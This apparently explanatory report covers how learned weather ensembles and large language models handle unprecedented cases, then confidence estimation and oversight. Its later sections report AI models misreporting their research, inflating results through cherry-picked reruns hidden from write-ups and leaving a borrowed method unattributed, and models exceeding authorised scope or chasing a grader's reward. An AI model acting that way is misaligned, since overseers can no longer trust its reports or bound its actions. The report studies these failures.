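*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. It tests two Google DeepMind models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The DeepMind ensembles performed better, including on record-breaking heat.

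The main measure for records was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). The score also covers days without records, so a model can't improve it by always predicting extremes. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based forecast's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. The table also shows how often the ensembles missed records entirely.

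| Ensemble | Observed records per forecast record, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member, ECMWF analysis | Records hotter than every member, weather stations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% | 50–52% |
| WeatherGen | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% | 50–52% |

The ideal value in the first column is 1. The second and third columns are less reliable for ranking the models, because they count only days when a record occurred. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble lowered its share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as the learned models' share. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records.

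The result also depends on which reconstruction of 2022 serves as the truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for that year and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the learned ensembles lost their consistent advantage, and the physics-based one had better Brier scores for records at midnight UTC. The learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%, when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

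For record heat, the evidence now favours learned ensembles, though it covers only one year. Wessel and colleagues note that their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 papers in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events. But nearly all the evaluations of such events in their review used models that give a single forecast, and the reviewers call for independent tests of learned ensembles.

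### Did the ensembles become less certain?

An ensemble's forecasts should spread out when they become less reliable. In the experiment with withheld cyclones, however, all 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee missed its true strength, and Sun and colleagues report that the model gave "no signal" of its error.

Running a network from different starting states produces an ensemble that shows how sensitive the forecast is to errors in the observations, but not what the network failed to learn, because every member has the same gap in its training data. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, built ensembles from three learned models by altering their starting states in four ways. The choice of model mattered more than the method of alteration. These ensembles were less skilful than both ECMWF's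 physics-based ensemble and a learned model trained to predict probabilities.

The learned ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested did much better. Across all forecasts, their spread was close to the size of their errors, while the physics-based ensemble's spread was only 65–70% of the size of its errors at short lead times. Their probabilities for record heat were also about right. During the July 2022 heatwave in London, the physics-based forecasts converged as the day approached, but all of them were below the observed temperature at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

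WeatherNext 2 was well calibrated for record heat on land but overconfident about cyclone winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. For the 2025 storms, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had too little spread in wind speed at intermediate lead times, and the analysed wind was too often stronger than in any ensemble member. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread at short and intermediate lead times.

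None of these results shows a learned ensemble spreading out because an event was unlike its training data. The heat forecasts show that an ensemble can give good probabilities for local records, but the experiments that withheld storms show that it can also be confidently wrong when the training data lack a whole class of events.

### The 2026 hurricane season

In ordinary use, learned models are now among the best hurricane forecasters. Google DeepMind published its cyclone model in *Nature* in August 2026, and its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

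Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared forecasts from the season up to early September. DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than any other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. Its path forecasts were also more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's.

In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm.

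A tropical storm's path is easier to learn than its peak strength. Sun and colleagues point out that the path depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are not rare even when the storm is. This explains why the networks trained without strong tropical storms could still predict where one would go. Chalumeau and colleagues found the same contrast in the 2025 season, when WeatherNext 2 located storms better than the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of 41 cases but underestimated their strongest winds.

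*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### How the successes and failures fit together

Almost every weather state lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Under the Gaussian rule, FourCastNet's 54,000 training states would be enough for only about 22 dimensions, but each state has 20 million numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite Balestriero and colleagues on this point and therefore define records by the range of a single variable. An ordinary day and a record heatwave both fall outside the hull, so being outside it can't explain why the models do worse on the heatwave.

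Neural networks can also fail to extrapolate in systems with few dimensions. Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Scher and Messori on the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with only three variables. A neural network trained on all of the system's usual states reproduced the system almost perfectly. When the researchers removed one region of those states from the training data, the network predicted very poorly there.

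Forecasts of unprecedented events seem to depend on whether the training data contain similar weather, at a similar strength, somewhere in the world. In 2024, GraphCast and another learned model predicted extreme rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was roughly twice the largest amount in the region's training data. Messori and colleagues report that researchers attribute this success to similar storms elsewhere in the world. The cyclone experiment supports that explanation, since training on strong storms in one ocean helped the model forecast storms in another.

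Predicting a record does not necessarily require extrapolation. A March heat record may be an ordinary July temperature there, or an ordinary March temperature a few hundred kilometres away. Many of the records that Zhang and colleagues counted may therefore have been new only for their place and month. A Category 5 storm was a clearer case of extrapolation for a network whose training data included no tropical storm above Category 2.

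Machine learning models and physics-based models have different weaknesses, so combining them can help. In July 2023, heavy rain flooded North China. A regional physics-based model using boundary conditions from a conventional global model gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 mm of rain only three days ahead. Using boundary conditions from Pangu-Weather, a machine learning model, it gave useful forecasts 8.5 days ahead.

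## Do large language models extrapolate, and does their confidence show it?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. People often want answers from it that nobody has written down, but it is hard to say which of those answers would be extrapolations, because text has no scale like pressure or wind speed. Forecasters can use those measurements to tell that a storm is stronger than any in their model's training data.

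### What counts as new in a text

The convex hull doesn't help us tell whether a language model is extrapolating. The simplest way to turn a text into numbers is to give each position one number per token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token that appears there and 0 for all the others. Every text is then a corner of a high-dimensional shape, like the yes/no inputs described earlier, and no corner is an average of other corners. Any text that isn't in the training data is therefore outside the hull, even if it differs from a training text by one comma.

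The support has the opposite problem. Almost nothing is outside it, because almost any sequence of words has some chance of being written. Excluding sequences with tiny probabilities doesn't fix this, because that would also exclude ordinary long sentences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token passages, and a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 of them.

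Distance from the nearest training example would be more useful, but companies usually keep their training data secret, so some benchmark makers keep their test questions secret. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, for example, consist of puzzles that people can solve without special training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report top scores only on hidden puzzles. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, though it may have trained on similar puzzles.

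Researchers therefore tend to describe what is new about a question. For a model that has learned to add three-digit numbers, a question could have unfamiliar wording, include the sum as one step in an unfamiliar combination of steps, use 40-digit numbers, or involve an operation the model has never seen. A model may cope with some of these changes and fail on others.

### Training on 26 letters

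In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained language models from scratch on an artificial task so that they could control exactly what was new to the models. Each problem applies two operations to a short string of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

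The models got every problem entirely right when the test used the same combinations of operations as training. They got 0.01% right when it used a new combination of familiar operations, and none when it used an operation absent from training. The next table reports results for the intermediate steps and the final answer separately.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
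| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

The second row is striking because two rotations of 13 places go all the way round the alphabet, so the right answer is the original string. In the last two rows, the models wrote the steps in the order they had learned, but their answers were still right because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

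Zhao and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The zero score on unseen operations was unavoidable, since a model trained only on these strings can't learn what a missing operation does. The failures on new combinations are also less surprising than they look. In the first row, every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a model that ignored the second instruction and always rotated after a shift would have fitted the training data perfectly. The correct rule fitted the same data equally well, but the models learned the wrong one.

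A person would probably have guessed correctly, because people expect an instruction to mean the same thing wherever it appears. Training on millions of different instructions encourages an LLM to treat them this way too, but training on three combinations doesn't. A further round of training quickly corrected the mistake, even though new combinations made up only about 0.015% of the data.

Models trained on four-letter strings similarly failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. On four letters, "move the first letter to the end" and "write the second, third and fourth letters, then the first" give the same result, but on ABCDE the first rule gives BCDEA and the second gives BCDA. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps also failed when that number changed. Among changes to wording, inserting a stray token did more damage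 than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or the operations mattered more than changes elsewhere.

The paper backs up its experiments with a bound. If the loss on any problem is between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any event. But if the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, which is more than the loss can ever be. The bound therefore says nothing about these tests. As an upper limit, it couldn't show that a model must fail anyway. It also makes no allowance for overfitting, so it holds only if the first term comes from held-out data.

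Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch. Two existing LLMs, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, showed similar trends after further training on the letter problems, which left the same ambiguity about which rule was right. The researchers acknowledge that the task leaves out much of the richness of language, and that nobody outside the companies that make commercial models can measure how far a question is from those models' training data.

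Other work they review suggests that the remedy is a better inductive bias. Cho and colleagues (2024) got small models to handle much longer sums by building the structure of addition into how the models represent each digit's position. But Shojaee and colleagues (2025) found that larger reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity.

### Games without instructions

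By 2026 the best LLMs could work out the rules of games they had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March, consists of small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, but no rules, list of objects or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time.

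| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two earliest scores come from Zeng and colleagues, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last two rows from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from AI.

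In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. A low score can therefore mean that a model did not retain what it had learned, rather than that it could not learn it.

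Playing a new game also differs from most of the extrapolation tasks in this report because the player can collect data. In Young's example of the hidden bit, a single new observation resolved the uncertainty that no amount of old data could. A model makes that kind of observation when it presses a button in an unfamiliar game and watches what happens. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a system that does this systematically, trying short bursts of actions and keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

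GPT-6 Astra worked similarly. It invented a compact notation for each game's objects and controls, and when it could run code, it wrote programs to model the game and plan moves. In one maze game, it used a program to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that finds the right rule and runs it as a program can apply that rule to positions far from any it has seen, much as the formula search did with the radial chirp.

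These games are still a favourable case. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Testing soon reveals a wrong hypothesis, and trying again is easy.

### A forecast that networks would never extrapolate

*The Extrapolation Problem*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, predicted that no amount of data or computing power would make such networks extrapolate. It argued that more data only widens the region in which a network interpolates. It proposed that a future GPT model could prove it wrong by designing a transistor using nothing written after 1930. The essay argued that the necessary physics was already known by then, so the rest was "a matter of doing the logic and math".

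Mathematics now provides a close equivalent, because the proof of an open problem can't be in the training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. Faisal describes two more proofs, one by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and one of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. These results show that LLMs can produce more than what is in their training data.

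The essay was right about how a plain network continues a curve, and one trained on the sine between −π and π still goes wrong beyond π. But an LLM can recognise the curve, write down sin(x) and have a computer evaluate it anywhere, so the extrapolation comes from the formula. One reader replied to the essay that large networks could learn good priors from their training data and apply them to many tasks. That has held up better than the forecast. Another reply, that networks can approximate any function, was much weaker, because the approximation theorems cover only a bounded region and don't determine which function the network will compute outside it.

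Proving a theorem isn't extrapolation in the logical sense, however far the proof is from any existing text, because the theorem follows from axioms the model already knows. The letter models, by contrast, could not have worked out what an unseen operation does, however much they reasoned. The advances of 2026 therefore show that LLMs can reach distant conclusions from what they know, but not that they can answer questions that depend on missing facts.

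Several weaker sceptical claims also remain unrefuted. Gary Marcus, whose earlier experiments with even numbers are mentioned above, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the model looks "pretty impressive". He takes its symbolic models of games as support for his long-held view that AI needs such models. He says the key unknown is how robust that ability is, and expects the best results in domains where someone can verify the answer.

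Other evidence supports this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts agents' progress on easily verified tasks with their performance in two case studies of open-ended research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what its user wants.

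Freeborn calls a similar pattern in neural networks generally "fractured understanding", in which a network's competence consists of many locally reliable pieces that share few underlying principles. Freeborn doesn't extend the account to LLMs, but if it applied to them, success on one hard problem would be a poor guide to success on the next.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

If success is this uneven, users need to know which answers to trust. One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to each token. Initial training rewards the model for matching token frequencies in its training text, which is a reason to expect these probabilities to be calibrated on similar text. Later training on instructions and rewards has a different goal and can undo this calibration.

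Even if a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense, its probabilities match what people write, which isn't always true. If 70% of writers repeat a myth, the model should give the myth a probability of 70%. The probability of a reply also depends on its wording and length. A model might give probabilities of 60% to "Paris", 20% to "It's Paris" and 15% to "The answer is Paris", so no single reply has a probability above 60%, although the model gives the city 95%. A 20-token answer in which every token has a probability of 95% has a probability of only 36%.

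Users can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply is more text from the same network, so a stated confidence of 90% is informative only if training has tied such figures to actual success rates. For an unfamiliar question, the figure is an extrapolation, like the answer. A model that states its confidence resembles the second model discussed earlier, which predicts the first model's errors from the same inputs.

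Another method is to ask the question several times and count how often the answers agree. Unlike the predictions of an ensemble, these answers all come from the same set of weights, so agreement shows only how varied one network's outputs are. Agreement also depends on the temperature, T. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales, so a lower temperature favours probable tokens more. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, the first comes up 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.1, with no change in the model's knowledge.

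Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures at temperatures from 0.00001 to 10. At the lowest setting, repeated samples are practically identical, so a model that was almost always wrong about new combinations would also have given the same answer almost every time. Their results also give reason not to judge an answer by the reasoning that precedes it. On the new combinations, the intermediate steps were always right and the answers almost never were, while on the reversed ones it was the other way round. They also cite Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's final answer often stayed the same when they corrupted or removed its written steps.

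The way tests are scored adds to the problem. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. If the test deducts c points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 80% for four. Penalties therefore favor abstaining when that chance is low, but a model can follow this rule only if it estimates its chance of being right well, and training can check those estimates only on questions with known answers.

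### Research reports that overstated their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that posed a new question and required real research to answer it. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

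Neither model's method came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models nevertheless inflated their results and overstated how original their methods were.

Much of the inflation came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Random variation alone makes this look like progress. If the scores of a useless method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. Fable 5's write-up contained only a passing mention of the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

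Both models wrote in their working notes that the reruns would falsely raise the scores, and Fable 5 described them there as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This doubt was missing from the reports, which suggests a reporting failure rather than overconfidence, and better calibration wouldn't fix that. Owen and Bye don't settle how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The comparison covers only one invention, so the 15% is weak evidence about research in general. The misleading reports are the more worrying result, because they meant that people had to check everything.

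Newer models did better, but apparently because they had already learned about the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without mentioning where the idea came from. A reader couldn't have told from the report alone whether the model had discovered the idea or remembered it.

### Proofs that need no error bar

A mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean can be checked without relying on the model's confidence. A small program, the checker, goes through the proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. This works whether or not the problem resembled anything in the training data. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the Lean version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. People still have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure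 it expresses what they meant, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

Checking a model's answers changes the question from how reliable each answer is to how many attempts are needed to find a correct one. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct. With a perfect checker, every accepted proof is correct, and about 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. If the checker is instead a person or another model that wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs, then in 1,000 attempts it would accept about one good proof and 50 bad ones, and only about 2% of accepted proofs would be correct. For difficult problems, where correct attempts are rare, a checker therefore has to be extremely accurate before it can replace an uncertainty estimate.

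Few tasks have a check that good. Testing a program catches only the errors that the tests cover. The games in ARC-AGI-3 give immediate and reliable feedback, but only about the situations a player has tried. The Epoch AI experiment had a measurable score, and the models raised it without improving the method. For medical advice or a business plan, the outcome may come months later or never become clear. Users then have to rely on the model's confidence or someone else's judgement.

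### Deferring when unsure

Some safety schemes let a model act alone when its confidence is high and refer the decision to a person when it is low. This is attractive because people can't review everything a fast system does, but it works only if the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests and makes mistakes on 1% of the 980 familiar ones and half of the 20 unfamiliar ones, or about 20 mistakes in total. If it refers the 20 unfamiliar requests to a person who gets them right, it avoids about half of the mistakes. If its confidence doesn't distinguish those requests and it refers 20 at random, it avoids 0.4 mistakes on average. The limits of out-of-distribution detectors described earlier suggest that a separate warning system can't be relied on to find the unfamiliar requests either.

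Developers can train models to stop or ask more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. On another benchmark, reported by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment against 9.3% for the next best model, largely because it asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and didn't leak personal data. But Mowshowitz complains that the same model often goes beyond what its users intended and seems to aim for whatever an AI grader would reward.

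Good results on such tests are useful, but they are averages over the situations tested. Even 100 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% in those situations. The trials would not limit how high the failure rate could be in situations unlike those tested.

A fixed rule avoids some of this difficulty. If an assistant needs approval to make any payment above a certain amount or to delete any file, the request doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But the rule causes more interruptions, and it protects only against the actions that someone thought to list.
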